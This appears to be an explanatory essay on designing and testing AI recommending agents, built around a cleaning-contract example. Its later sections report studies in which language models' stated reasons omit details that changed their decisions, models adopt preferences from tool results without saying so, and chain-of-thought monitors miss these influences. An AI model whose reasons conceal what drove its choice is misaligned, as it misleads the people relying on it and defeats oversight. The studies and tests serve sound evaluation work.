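Suppose the claim is that the company should hire B, and b is 0.5. The model gives 0.8 to the argument that B rarely misses a shift and 0.6 to the objection that B charges more than A. The final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the system accepts the claim. Then the manager notices that the attendance figures come from B's own brochure and adds this as an attack of strength 0.5 on the supporting argument. That argument's strength drops to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the final score falls to 0.4, and the system rejects the claim.

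Freedman and colleagues proved that strengthening an argument on one side can never push the final score towards the other side, but it may have no effect. If one supporting argument already has strength 1, the combined support is 1 however strong the others are. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) describes an interactive version for yes-or-no decisions in which users make such changes themselves, and *MArgE* (2025) extends the method to several language models.

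The graph faithfully records the calculation, but the language model still writes and rates the arguments, and it may also supply the starting score. The starting score matters a lot. Freedman and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model and dataset. With one argument on each side, accuracy was higher in 21 of them when the model's own estimate replaced the neutral start. On medical claims, GPT-4o scored 74% from a neutral start, 83% from its own estimate and 85% when simply asked for the answer. The version that relied only on visible arguments was therefore the least accurate, and much of the accuracy of the version with the model's own starting estimate came from that estimate, which nobody had explained.

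Results with a newer model follow the same pattern. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) compared methods for predicting the outcomes of debates and similar disputes, including US Supreme Court cases. The original argument-graph method got about 65% right, against 74.4% for asking the language model directly. A redesigned method, which built its arguments around what each speaker had said, reached 78.4%. But it took its starting score from a separate model built to rate answers, which got 77.0% right by itself. Replacing this starting score with a neutral one lowered accuracy. A starting score of 0.9 is also hard to overturn, because the attacking side has to be stronger than the supporting side by more than 0.44.

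Han, Xiong and Ma also built a system for checking facts against retrieved documents. When two documents conflict, the more credible one counts against the other, and a fixed procedure determines which documents to accept. A language model then receives all the documents, their credibility scores and the list of accepted documents, and writes the answer. This often worked better than giving the model only the documents. The system is weaker as a record of reasoning, because the model can ignore the list.

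Most of these systems judge one claim at a time, but ArgEval compares several options. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) applies it to glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Before ArgEval is used for any patient, a language model lists the possible treatments from the clinical guidelines, links each one to the passages that mention it, and builds an argument graph for each. Many of the arguments have conditions. For example, one argument against a treatment applies only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on a standard scale of everyday functioning. For each patient, code removes the arguments whose conditions aren't met and calculates a score for every treatment.

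Dejl and colleagues report that their system performs competitively with a reasoning model while using a fraction of the computation per case. Because all patients share the same graphs, a physician who corrects an argument changes the advice for every later patient it applies to. In their case study, a correction prompted by one patient substantially improved the system's performance. A mistaken correction would spread just as widely, so someone should rerun old cases before accepting one. The list of treatments also needs checking, because the language model put one drug, lomustine, in the wrong category, although the error happened to do no harm.

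### Letting models set the weights

Other systems of 2025 and 2026 ask language models for criteria and weights. Several use the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty set out in 1980 and which derives weights by comparing two criteria at a time. A rating of 1 means the two matter equally, and 9 means the first is extremely more important. If an agent rates price at 3 against reliability, and reliability at 3 against speed, it should rate price at 9 against speed to be consistent. If it instead rates price and speed as equal, the method's measure of inconsistency is about 0.49, well above the usual limit of 0.1. Code can reject such weights, though consistent weights may still be wrong.

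Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, tried the whole method on 60 legal questions with four small, older models. GPT-4o-mini got 73.3% right with ordinary prompting, 78.3% when a single prompt told it to follow the method, and 81.7% when the system assembled its own team of agents, which is five more questions than with ordinary prompting. With a fixed team of agents it got only 61.7%, and Mistral 7B fell from 68.3% to 43.3% when it worked through the method in three separate steps. People found the method hard too. The researchers discarded 12 of 20 sets of judgements from pairs of law students as invalid or inconsistent.

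Sensible-looking criteria were a poor guide to good decisions. A language-model judge compared the criteria from three versions of the method with those people had chosen. For GPT-4o-mini, the judge picked the three-step version as the closest match on 40 of 75 questions and the single-prompt version on 13. But the single-prompt version agreed with people's final decisions 80% of the time, compared with 61% for the three-step version. A manager who approves an agent's criteria because they sound right therefore learns little about whether its choice is sound.

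The team's design also leaves two gaps. The agents that choose the criteria and weights have already seen the options, so a preference for one option could influence the weights. A language-model agent does the final scoring and names the winner, so a reader has to redo the arithmetic to check the result.

*Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) describes a system in which several agents separately propose options and criteria, which the system then merges. It can then flag unusual scores and identify the criteria that most influenced the result. *CritLens* (2026) treats the model's criteria as a first draft and gives people a visual tool for removing invented criteria and adding missing ones. I find the second approach more sensible because the priorities belong to the person who has to live with the decision.

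### A procedure in five stages

An organisation can combine the useful parts of these designs. For the cleaning contract, the procedure would run as follows:

1. **Fix the criteria and weights.** The manager approves them before the agent opens a bid. Since a weight means little without a range, the manager also sets one, such as annual prices between £80,000 and £120,000. If a bid falls outside it, the program logs any change to the range or the weights.
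2. **Log every option and every rejection.** Code lists all the bidders in the folder, so the agent can't lose one. Each rejection names the minimum standard that the bidder failed and the evidence. An unreadable file counts as a problem for someone to fix and never as a reason to reject.
3. **Score each option.** The agent gives every score a link to its source and applies a written scale, for example one that fixes how many missed shifts earn a 5.
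4. **Compute the ranking in ordinary code.** The code reads the stored weights and scores and nothing else. It also calculates how small a change would produce a different winner.
5. **Write the recommendation from the record.** The language model receives the record without the bids, and code checks that the winner and the figures in its text match.

The fourth stage makes the recorded weights and scores the real cause of the ranking, just as Rule 037 was a cause of MYCIN's advice. Anyone can change a score, run the code again and see the effect. The fifth stage keeps the prose consistent with the calculation, so the agent can't say A ranked first because of its insurance if insurance added no points to A's score. Neither stage makes the scores fairer.

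The scores and filters can still depend on judgements that the record doesn't explain. The process a model uses to give a bid a 7 is opaque, and the link shows only the evidence the model cited. If the agent proposed a minimum standard after reading the bids, the log will make a rejection based on that standard look more principled than it was.

A summarising agent can skip the weights, scores and ranking code, but it still needs the log and the links. If the manager will use the summary to choose, the agent also needs the full list of bidders. ArgEval comes closest to the full procedure because it prepares its options and arguments in advance, links treatments to guideline passages and uses code for the calculation.

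### When the agent starts with a favourite

An agent could follow all five stages and still produce a misleading record. Suppose it reads the bids and starts to favour B, perhaps because B is famous. With D eliminated, A leads B by 7.2 to 7.1. If the agent raises B's score for speed from 7 to 8, B's total rises to 7.3 and B wins the contract. The new score would still have a source, the code would add it up correctly, and the explanation would match the record.

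Fixing the weights early removes one way to make the record justify an option the agent already favours. ArgEval goes further by settling the arguments and their strengths before a case arrives, although a language model still extracts the facts of the case and could misread them. Few companies have guidelines for choosing a cleaner that are as detailed as clinical guidelines, but a written scoring scale serves the same purpose in a simpler form.

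Designers can also limit what the scoring model sees. It can score one criterion at a time, for all the bidders together, without their names or the weights. A model that doesn't know the weights or the other scores can't tell how many points B needs. Public buyers do something similar when they have evaluators judge the quality of bids before opening the prices. But dividing the work doesn't always help. In the AHP experiments, GPT-4o-mini did worse with the fixed team of agents than with ordinary prompting.

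Several developers use more than one scorer. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) takes inspiration for part of its method from a procedure by Vahidnia, in which several instances of a language model propose weights. The procedure removes outliers and moves the remaining weights towards the average until the level of agreement stabilises. This reduces random variation but does little to correct a preference that the instances share. If the instances tend to favour famous names, the outlier may be the only one that judged B fairly. Using models from different developers should help somewhat, and so should keeping the original scores as well as the average.

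All of this multiplies the work. Scoring twenty bids on ten criteria takes two hundred scores with one scorer and six hundred with three. The code can pick out the scores that matter most. If the record contains only A, B and C, someone should read the source behind each of A's and B's six scores, because a one-point error in any of them could change the winner. If the record also includes D, no single one-point error can change the winner.

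## Presenting options so that the decision-maker can question them

A decision record helps only if the manager looks at it. If the screen shows "Hire A" at the top and puts two hundred scores behind a link, many managers will read only the recommendation. Some designers have therefore changed what people see when they decide.

| Design | What the person sees | What the person can ask or change | Flaw it can reveal |
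|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence without a verdict | Points for and against each option | Which options to examine | A close rival, or a serious drawback of the favourite |
| Feedback on the person's own plan | Their own reasoning, with comments | The plan, after reading the comments | A gap or overlap in the plan |
| Editable reasoning | Assumptions, evidence, scores and weights | Any of these, before the final answer | A choice that depends on a weak assumption or on weights the person rejects |
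| Questions before the answer | A few questions, then a recommendation | Their stated priorities | A mismatch between the advice and those priorities |

### Evidence without a verdict

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks readers to imagine two friends, Bluster and Prudence, with equally good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives you the evidence for and against it, does the same for any alternative you raise, and never says which option to choose. Miller thinks most AI advice resembles Bluster's and should be more like Prudence's, and calls this second approach evaluative AI.

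Miller sketches a screen for a doctor examining a patch of skin. The tool highlights the three most likely of seven diagnoses. When the doctor clicks on one of them, a skin cancer called basal cell carcinoma, the tool shows the evidence for and against it. The patch's colour, scarring, position on the back and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour are evidence against it. The doctor can then open the other two diagnoses. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) turned the idea into working software that extracts such evidence from skin images.

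Miller argues that a single recommendation takes control away from decision-makers. Someone who rejects it gets little further help, since even a contrastive explanation only tells them why the other options were not recommended. A recommendation also encourages fixation, in which people look for support for one option and neglect the rest. It doesn't suit the way experienced people often decide, which is to think of a likely option quickly and then test it. In Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, which Miller cites, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best performers reached a conclusion quickly and then looked for evidence against it.

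When Miller polled the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. The poll is poor evidence about what people want at work, because the audience was choosing between two imaginary friends and the name "Bluster" is unflattering.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version for judging whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. For each fact about the house, they calculated a weight of evidence:

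weight of evidence = log [ P(fact, given this price band) ÷ P(fact, given the other bands) ]

If 60% of high-priced houses have a certain feature and only 20% of other houses do, the ratio is 3. The feature's weight is the logarithm of this ratio. A ratio above 1 gives a positive weight, which supports a high price, and a ratio below 1 gives a negative weight, which counts against a high price. One group of participants saw the weights of six features for all three price bands but no prediction. Another group saw the model's prediction and the weights for the predicted band only.

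The full display was good at revealing near ties. For one house, the evidence for a low price and for a medium price was about equally mixed, and some participants wrote that either could be right. People who saw only the predicted band could not see this. The display failed when the evidence was misleading. For another house, all the evidence on a medium price was favourable and some of the evidence on a high price was strongly unfavourable. Everyone who saw this chose medium, but the right answer was high. Across the houses, people with the full display still matched the model's wrong predictions less often than people who saw the prediction (53% against 74%).

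The method doesn't transfer directly to the cleaning contract. Evidence can make it more probable that a house will sell in a particular one of the three bands, but "hire B" is a choice, not a fact that evidence can make more probable. A tool could weigh the evidence that B will miss fewer than five shifts next year, but the manager would still have to decide how much reliability matters. Miller's own comparison of kinds of decision support doesn't list helping people work out what matters to them as something evaluative AI does.

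If the tool withholds its verdict, the manager still won't know that it dropped Supplier D early. The tool can also favour an option without recommending it, by listing five arguments for Supplier A and two for Supplier B. A lopsided list like this is harder to challenge than a ranking, because a manager who distrusts a ranking can ask for the weights behind it.

Busy people may just want an answer, and Miller concedes that evaluative AI will probably take more mental effort and that people may like it less. Miller recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore, and accepts that recommendations may be best for decisions at scale. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, makes much the same distinction. Le and colleagues found no significant difference in time between their groups,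 which both averaged about 18 minutes, but their participants had three options and six facts per house. A manager who has to review the evidence on twenty bids will surely need longer than one who reads a single name.

### Feedback on the person's own plan

It is prudent to start by asking decision-makers what they propose, and some systems do this. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes one that uses a prediction model to look for flaws in a person's argument about a house price. The system reduced overreliance compared with ordinary AI advice, but required more mental effort.

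A language model can comment on a plan written in ordinary prose. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants, both running on GPT-4o. ExtendAI asked people to write down what they wanted to buy or sell and why, then returned their text with comments inserted in bold. RecommendAI suggested a portfolio of two to four funds, with reasons, when people pressed a button.

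The 21 participants managed a pretend portfolio for a fairly cautious 40-year-old with a ten-year horizon. They could choose from 31 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. Eighteen of the participants had invested in such funds before. They all invested $10,000 without help, then revised the portfolio twice, once with each assistant, in random order. For each revision, they received another $10,000 and invented news and prices. They could consult each assistant only once.

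| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for the round | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Funds examined, out of 31 | 19.7 | 12.9 |
| Average increase in countries held | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Confident before seeing the result | 67% | 86% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |
| Preferred this assistant | 10 people | 11 people |

People spent about half of their ExtendAI time writing out the plan. Reicherts and colleagues conclude that ExtendAI led to slightly better outcomes, mainly because it spread the money more evenly across countries. The evidence for this is thin, because RecommendAI did slightly better at balancing industries, the results varied far more between people than between assistants, and the researchers ran no significance tests. The drop from confidence to satisfaction with RecommendAI is more striking and may mean that people had accepted risks they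 didn't understand, although their satisfaction also depended on how an invented market moved.

Reicherts and colleagues infer two kinds of user from the even split in preferences, one that welcomes ready-made recommendations and one that wants to stay involved. Their list of participants suggests another explanation, that people tended to prefer the assistant they used first. Seven of the ten people who used ExtendAI first preferred it, and eight of the eleven who used RecommendAI first preferred that, making 15 of the 21 in all. With so few people, this pattern may be due to chance, but it weakens the evidence for two kinds of user.

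According to the interviews, RecommendAI brought up funds that people hadn't considered, while ExtendAI found gaps in their reasoning. For example, one participant had planned to buy only one of two similar funds, and ExtendAI pointed out that the two had different focuses. But people could also use ExtendAI's feedback to confirm what they already thought. One participant admitted to looking for "sentences confirming my strategy".

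Timing also mattered. People with half-formed plans reported getting the most from ExtendAI, while some who had worked out a full plan stuck to it. RecommendAI's suggestions often came too early, before people had thought for themselves. After studying pilots who have to divert to another airport, Zhang (2025) similarly concluded in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* that AI should support the steps leading up to the choice, and that any recommendation should come towards the end. This approach may also suit people in a hurry, since pilots in an experiment described by Reicherts and colleagues decided faster when a recommendation was combined with support along the way.

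### One investment, two designs

One participant's plan shows what such feedback can miss. This person wanted to put $2,000 each into technology, clean energy and healthcare funds because of a "boom" in each sector. Another $2,000 would go into emerging markets and $2,180 into a fund that tracks large US companies.

ExtendAI commented that the technology fund depended on a few large companies, that the clean-energy fund was concentrated in a few companies and countries, and that the healthcare fund was heavily weighted towards the United States. It also pointed out that the participant already held the US fund. These warnings are useful, and people can easily overlook an existing holding when they consider one purchase at a time.

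But the feedback didn't question whether the three booms would last, or whether current prices already reflected them. It praised the participant's "good understanding of current market trends". It also didn't mention that the three boom funds together took $6,000 of the $10,180, or 59%, in a cautious investor's portfolio. Because its designers had told the AI to avoid recommending particular funds, it named no steadier alternative, whereas RecommendAI suggested a global low-volatility fund to another participant.

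Suppose the investor had used an evaluative tool instead. If asked about the clean-energy fund, the tool might list long-term growth as a point in favour, and sharp price swings and dependence on a few companies as points against. If then asked about the low-volatility fund, it might list smaller swings and holdings in many countries as points in favour, and as a point against, that the fund is likely to lag when markets rise. The investor could then see the case for a cautious option that ExtendAI never mentioned.

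Because this design assesses one fund at a time, it would not reveal that three reasonable purchases add up to a risky portfolio unless the investor proposed all three together. The low-volatility fund also gets assessed only if the investor thinks to ask about it or the tool lists it. Neither design determines how much growth the investor should give up for stability.

### Reasoning that people can edit

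*Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) lets people set the weights in that trade-off. The researchers first interviewed five professionals who make or recommend business decisions. The interviewees complained that chatbots gave long answers, cited a whole report instead of the relevant table, and left assumptions unstated. One said that "solving the wrong problem faster is still the wrong problem" and wanted the software to ask questions first.

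A Criticality user uploads a report and asks a question. A language model then writes out its reasoning in order: the goal, key questions, assumptions, perspectives, concepts, a comparison of the options, conclusions and likely consequences. The user can correct each part before the model writes the next, so a correction to the goal can affect everything that follows. The written reasoning therefore has some influence over the result, unlike reasons written afterwards.

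The system searches the report for passages relevant to each claim and labels each passage on a five-point scale, from strong support to strong contradiction. The user can click to open the passage. If the report contradicts an assumption or offers too little support for it, the system switches the assumption off and leaves it out of the next step, but the user can switch it back on. In the paper's example, a student uses a 290-page jobs report to help choose a career. The system switches off an assumption about how quickly people can master technical skills. The student reads the contradicting chart and restores the assumption, because it should reflect the student's own situation and not the report's.

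The comparison table shows each option's score on each criterion, with a slider that sets each criterion's weight from 1 to 10. When the user moves a slider, the system recalculates each option's weighted sum and reorders the options. A manager choosing a cleaning firm could find the near tie between firms A and B by moving the price slider slightly.

The scores need careful interpretation because each one combines the user's preferences, the quality of the reasoning and the balance of the evidence. An option can therefore score badly because it is poor or because the report contains conflicting evidence about it. In the career example, specialising in AI gets a low score for speed of learning, and the breakdown shows that contradictory data lowered it. A manager would want to distinguish these cases, since a good bidder with too little paperwork should get a phone call rather than a low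 score. To do so, the manager has to open the breakdown.

Another feature partly defeats the purpose of asking people for their goals. When the system rates a goal as too vague, the user can press a button to have the model rewrite it. In the example, the rewrite adds leadership and continual learning to the student's goal, and the student approves it with a click. The final recommendation may then fit priorities that the model supplied.

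Chang and colleagues tested Criticality with 13 people. Each worked on two document-based decisions, one with Criticality and one with ChatGPT 5 Pro, and wrote a rationale for each. Participants could correct the reasoning as it developed, and often preferred Criticality. Raters who didn't know which tool a participant had used judged the rationales written with Criticality better.

This is encouraging for people who have to defend a decision to colleagues. It is weaker evidence that they chose better, because Criticality's summary of trade-offs and linked evidence already supplies much of what a good written rationale needs. The study was also small, and the system comes from the research arm of Tableau, which sells data-analysis software.

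### Asking about priorities first

Sliders let people correct the weights after the agent has proposed them. An agent can instead ask about their priorities first, as AI assistants increasingly do. For the cleaning contract, it might ask whether the manager would pay more for a firm that rarely misses a shift, rather than guess how much reliability matters.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how such questions affect the way people read the answer. They gave 180 people everyday decisions such as buying a car, renting a flat or planning a group dinner. Each decision had three parts, each with a firm requirement and an open preference. A smart lock, for instance, had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

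Half of the participants got an answer straight away. The other half first answered questions about their preferences on two of the three parts, then got an answer that followed those preferences. Everyone saw three answers, one correct and two that each broke a single requirement. A wrong answer about the lock might match a preference for self-installation but recommend a lock that takes two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could catch the error by comparing the answer with them.

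People who got questions felt better understood, were more satisfied, and asked for fewer changes to suit their tastes. They also checked less. Their average reading time fell from 81 seconds to 55, and they reported less need to double-check, although their general trust in the assistant was no higher. They accepted 52% of the wrong answers unchanged, compared with 39% among people who got no questions.

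Acceptance of correct answers also rose, from 61% to 76%, so the gap between correct and wrong answers stayed about the same, at 22 points without questions and 24 with them. The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any answer, without making them much worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

Among people who got questions, the location of the error made a large difference. When the error was in a part the assistant had asked about, 60% accepted the wrong answer, and people named the error in 23% of cases. When it was elsewhere, 43% accepted the wrong answer, and people named the error in 37% of cases. These last figures are close to those for people who got no questions, who accepted 39% of wrong answers and named the error in 38%. People seem to have relaxed mainly about the parts they had already discussed.

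Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make people feel that they have settled that part of the decision, or a paragraph that reflects their own choice may look right to them. The experiment can't distinguish between them, because the assistant's answers always followed the stated preferences. It also involved no real purchases, and people may check more carefully when they are spending their own money.

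However, the errors tested were relatively easy to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement but only one found a factual error that contradicted the sources, so the main experiment left out factual errors. A manager may therefore do worse than the participants in the main experiment if a recommendation contains a wrong price.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants show which requirements they have checked, and run extra checks on the parts they asked about. In the cleaning case, ordinary code could do some of this. Suppose the agent asks whether the manager prefers daytime or evening cleaning, the manager picks evenings, and the agent recommends a firm that works then. The manager's answer has no bearing on whether the firm is insured, but the code can still compare the firm's insurance and start date with the company's minimum standards. The screen can then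 show each requirement next to the line of the bid that meets it.

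## Tests on models: whether the stated reasons match what drove the choice

A screen that sets each requirement beside the line of the bid that meets it can show the manager that firm A qualifies, but not why the agent preferred A to other qualifying firms. The reasons the agent gives may all be true of A without having influenced the choice, so finding out whether they did requires an experiment on the agent.

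### Counting changes and mentions

In the usual experiment, a counterfactual test, the tester changes one detail, such as the order of the bids, and checks whether the recommendation changes. If it does, the tester looks for that detail in the stated reasons. The main measure is the share of changed recommendations whose stated reasons don't mention the detail.

Suppose the company has kept the bids for 200 past cleaning contracts. For each contract, a tester adds a sentence to one bid saying that the bidder sponsors a local football club, which is irrelevant to cleaning. The agent now recommends a different firm for 30 of the contracts, and it mentions the sponsorship in its reasons for 6 of those. It doesn't mention it for the other 24, so the measure is 24 ÷ 30, or 80%.

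That figure is misleading, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. When the tester reruns the 200 original folders unchanged, 10 recommendations change anyway. Roughly 10 of the 30 changes would therefore have happened without the sponsorship, and an agent isn't at fault for not mentioning something that had no effect. The sponsorship caused the other 20 or so. If all 6 mentions belong to those 20, the sponsorship is missing from the stated reasons in 14 of them, or 70%.

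The true share could be higher, since an agent sometimes mentions a detail that made no difference, and the tester can't tell which of the 30 changes happened by chance. It could also be lower, because the count of 10 chance changes is partly luck. With 15 chance changes, the same arithmetic gives 9 out of 15, or 60%. If 30 recommendations had changed on the identical reruns, the sponsorship would have had no visible effect, so the 80% would be meaningless.

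The direction of the changes is another guide. Chance should move about as many recommendations away from the sponsor as towards it, whereas a sponsorship that helps will move most of them towards it. McNemar's test, a standard statistical check for paired results, compares the number of changes one way (b) with the number the other way (c):

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

If 24 of the 30 changes favoured the sponsor and 6 went against it, the result is (24 − 6)² ÷ 30 = 10.8, far above the usual threshold of 3.84. A split of 16 to 14 gives only 0.13.

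*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) reports a real case of balanced changes. Tripathy and Buckmann gave a language model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically White. The decision differed in 22 pairs. The model approved only the applicant with the White-sounding name in 12 of them and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 10, which doesn't suggest a consistent preference. But the names probably did change those 22 outcomes, because Tripathy and Buckmann took each decision directly from the model's scores for "approve" and "deny", without random sampling. A test of direction will miss a detail that helps some applicants and hurts as many others, which is a good reason to do the identical reruns as well.

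The share of changes that go unmentioned also doesn't measure how often the agent is swayed. In the football example, the sponsorship changed about 14 of 200 recommendations, or 7%, without being mentioned. An agent that fails to mention 90% of such influences but is swayed in one contract in a thousand does less harm than one that fails to mention 30% but is swayed in half of them.

### From quiz hints to hiring decisions

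Researchers first ran these tests on quizzes. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that misleading features in a prompt, such as a suggested answer, could change a model's answers even though its chain of thought rarely mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted hints in multiple-choice questions for two models that write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the method to 12 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

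Screening job candidates is closer to a recommending agent's work than answering quiz questions with a planted answer key. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models which candidates to interview, using résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. In one set-up, Claude 4 Sonnet picked Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than White and male ones. The decision differed between versions of the same résumé in 63 cases, and the model's reasoning didn't mention race or gender in any of them. Some of the 63 differences may be due to chance, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a large gap in one direction.

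The gap depended on the rest of the prompt. With short test prompts that included a warning against discrimination, four open-weight models showed gaps of about 2 points or less. When Karvonen and Marks kept the same warnings but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture, one model's gap reached 11 points. A company should therefore test an agent with the full prompt it will use at work, because a shorter prompt may not reveal the gap.

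### An automated search for unmentioned influences

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to look at race and gender, but a company testing a purchasing agent might never think of the football club. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such details. They report a detail if it consistently shifts decisions in one direction and no more than 30% of the responses cite it when the decision flips. They call this an "unverbalized bias", where "bias" means any consistent shift, fair or unfair.

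The search takes four steps:

1. Code sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes details that might influence a decision, without seeing any of the tested model's answers.
2. For each detail, a model writes two versions of an application, one that adds or strengthens the detail and one that removes or weakens it. Another model rejects details whose two versions also differ in other ways. This check threw out 42% of the proposals.
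3. The tested model decides on the unaltered applications. If its reasons cite a detail in more than 30% of them, the search drops that detail, because the model already discusses it openly.
4. The tested model decides on both versions of a small sample, then of larger ones. At each stage, a language model checks the flipped decisions for mentions, and McNemar's test compares the flips in each direction.

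The search also sets a stricter threshold when it tests more details. Without this adjustment, testing 100 harmless details at the usual 5% level would produce about five false alarms.

Arcuschin and colleagues applied the method to seven models and three kinds of decision. The table shows how many models had each unmentioned bias.

| Task | Applications | Favoured women | Favoured minority applicants by race or ethnicity | Other details |
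|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 | 5 | Spanish ability (1) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 | 2 | English proficiency (3), formal tone (2), minority religion (1) |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 | 4 | None |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Each explanation is reasonable by itself, and a loan officer who saw only one could check every figure and find nothing wrong. Across the 2,500 applications, the model approved people with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. In cases where changing the religion changed the decision, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion.

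To test the search, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour particular details. In half of the 80 cases they told it to keep the preference out of its reasoning, and in the other half to state it. The search found 85% of the hidden preferences and correctly excluded all the stated ones. It is less reliable for finding every bias, because it can test only the details that the first model proposes and its results can vary between runs. In five runs on the loan task, it found the gender bias every time but the English proficiency bias only four times.

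The results for Grok 4.1 Fast show a weakness in counting mentions. The search found no unmentioned biases in this model's admissions decisions, largely because the model brings up race and gender so often. It mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan cases it sometimes called such details "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count a dismissal like this as a mention, so the search drops the detail even if it did affect the decision. A manager who reads that an agent disregarded the football club can't tell from that statement alone whether it did.

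Few buyers have enough records of their own to make this search useful. In 200 contracts, an effect of 3.7 points would produce about seven extra changes in one direction. If ten other changes happened by chance, split evenly between the two directions, the totals would be 12 and 5. McNemar's test gives 2.9 for those totals, which is below the threshold. An agent's developer, or a group of buyers who pool their cases, could test the thousands of examples needed.

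### Preferences that arrive through tools

In the hiring and loan tests, everything the model needed was in the prompt. A recommending agent collects much of its information with tools, for example by searching the manager's email or opening old contracts. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way information reaches a model affects how well its stated reasons match what drove its choice. The evaluation, FACE-Eval, has 5,100 samples built around contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. All but 100 contain a clue to the user's leanings.

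The clue arrives either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call, with identical wording. It may be a plain summary of the user's views, or raw material such as emails and browsing history from which the model has to infer them. Gema and colleagues then check whether the answer takes the user's side and whether the chain of thought records a decision to tailor the answer. A passing reference to the clue doesn't count. Their main measure is the share of all eligible answers that follow the clue without recording that decision:

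unmentioned adoption = share that follow the clue × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half the answers follow the clue and 40% of those record the decision, unmentioned adoption is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

All 15 open-weight models tested adopted clues without mentioning them more often when the clues came from tools, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Unmentioned adoption was also more common with raw material than with summaries in 28 of 30 comparisons. A preference is therefore most likely to go unmentioned when it comes from a document that the agent opened for some other purpose, which is where agents find most of their material.

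Part of the gap may be due to chance. Each question has two sides, so an answer can match the user's view even if the clue had no effect, and then the model has no decision to record. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving out questions on which the model took a firm position without any clue. They can't eliminate it, because a model that ignored tool results more often could still match them by chance and would have nothing to record.

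For the cleaning contract, the agent could give the manager false confirmation. Suppose it searches the manager's email for the contract terms and finds a message praising firm A. It then recommends A, citing price and insurance. The manager, who already liked A, takes this as an independent opinion, although it partly repeats the view in the email. The tool log would show that the agent opened the message, along with many harmless ones, but not that the message influenced the recommendation.

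Instructions did not reliably narrow the gap between tools and user messages. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer, the gap narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models more often adopted clues in the user's message without mentioning them. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by no more than 7 points in any of them.

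### Passing remarks and multi-step reasoning

Some influences are easier to find in a chain of thought than others. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, studied the influence of details that users mention in passing. In one part of their benchmark, models make everyday choices between two options, such as which flight to book. They record a model's usual choice, then add a remark that counts against it, for instance that people have criticised the airline's labour practices. In another part, models rate essays, job candidates, medical cases and creative writing from 1 to 10, with and without an irrelevant detail.

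A second AI system, the monitor, then reads the chain of thought and judges whether the detail played a part. Duzan and Stickland tell the monitor exactly which detail to look for, which makes its task easy. A manager reading a recommendation would seldom know which detail to check.

In the two-option choices, the remarks changed between 31% and 53% of decisions across the seven models. The monitor detected the influence in only 16% of those changes on average. It did better on ratings, where it detected 57% of the significant shifts overall and 46% of those in hiring. In a separate arm on deliberate concealment, monitors generally detected the influence more often than with incidental remarks.

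Telling the models which factors to consider made detection worse. When Duzan and Stickland told them to base two-option choices on practical factors such as price and timing, and not on background remarks, the remarks changed almost as many decisions as before, but detection fell from 16% to 5%. A similar instruction for ratings cut detection in hiring from 46% to 9%. In some rating cases, the model discussed the detail and dismissed it, but the rating still shifted. A purchasing agent told to consider only price, reliability and speed may therefore give reasons that discuss only those three while something else still affects its choice.

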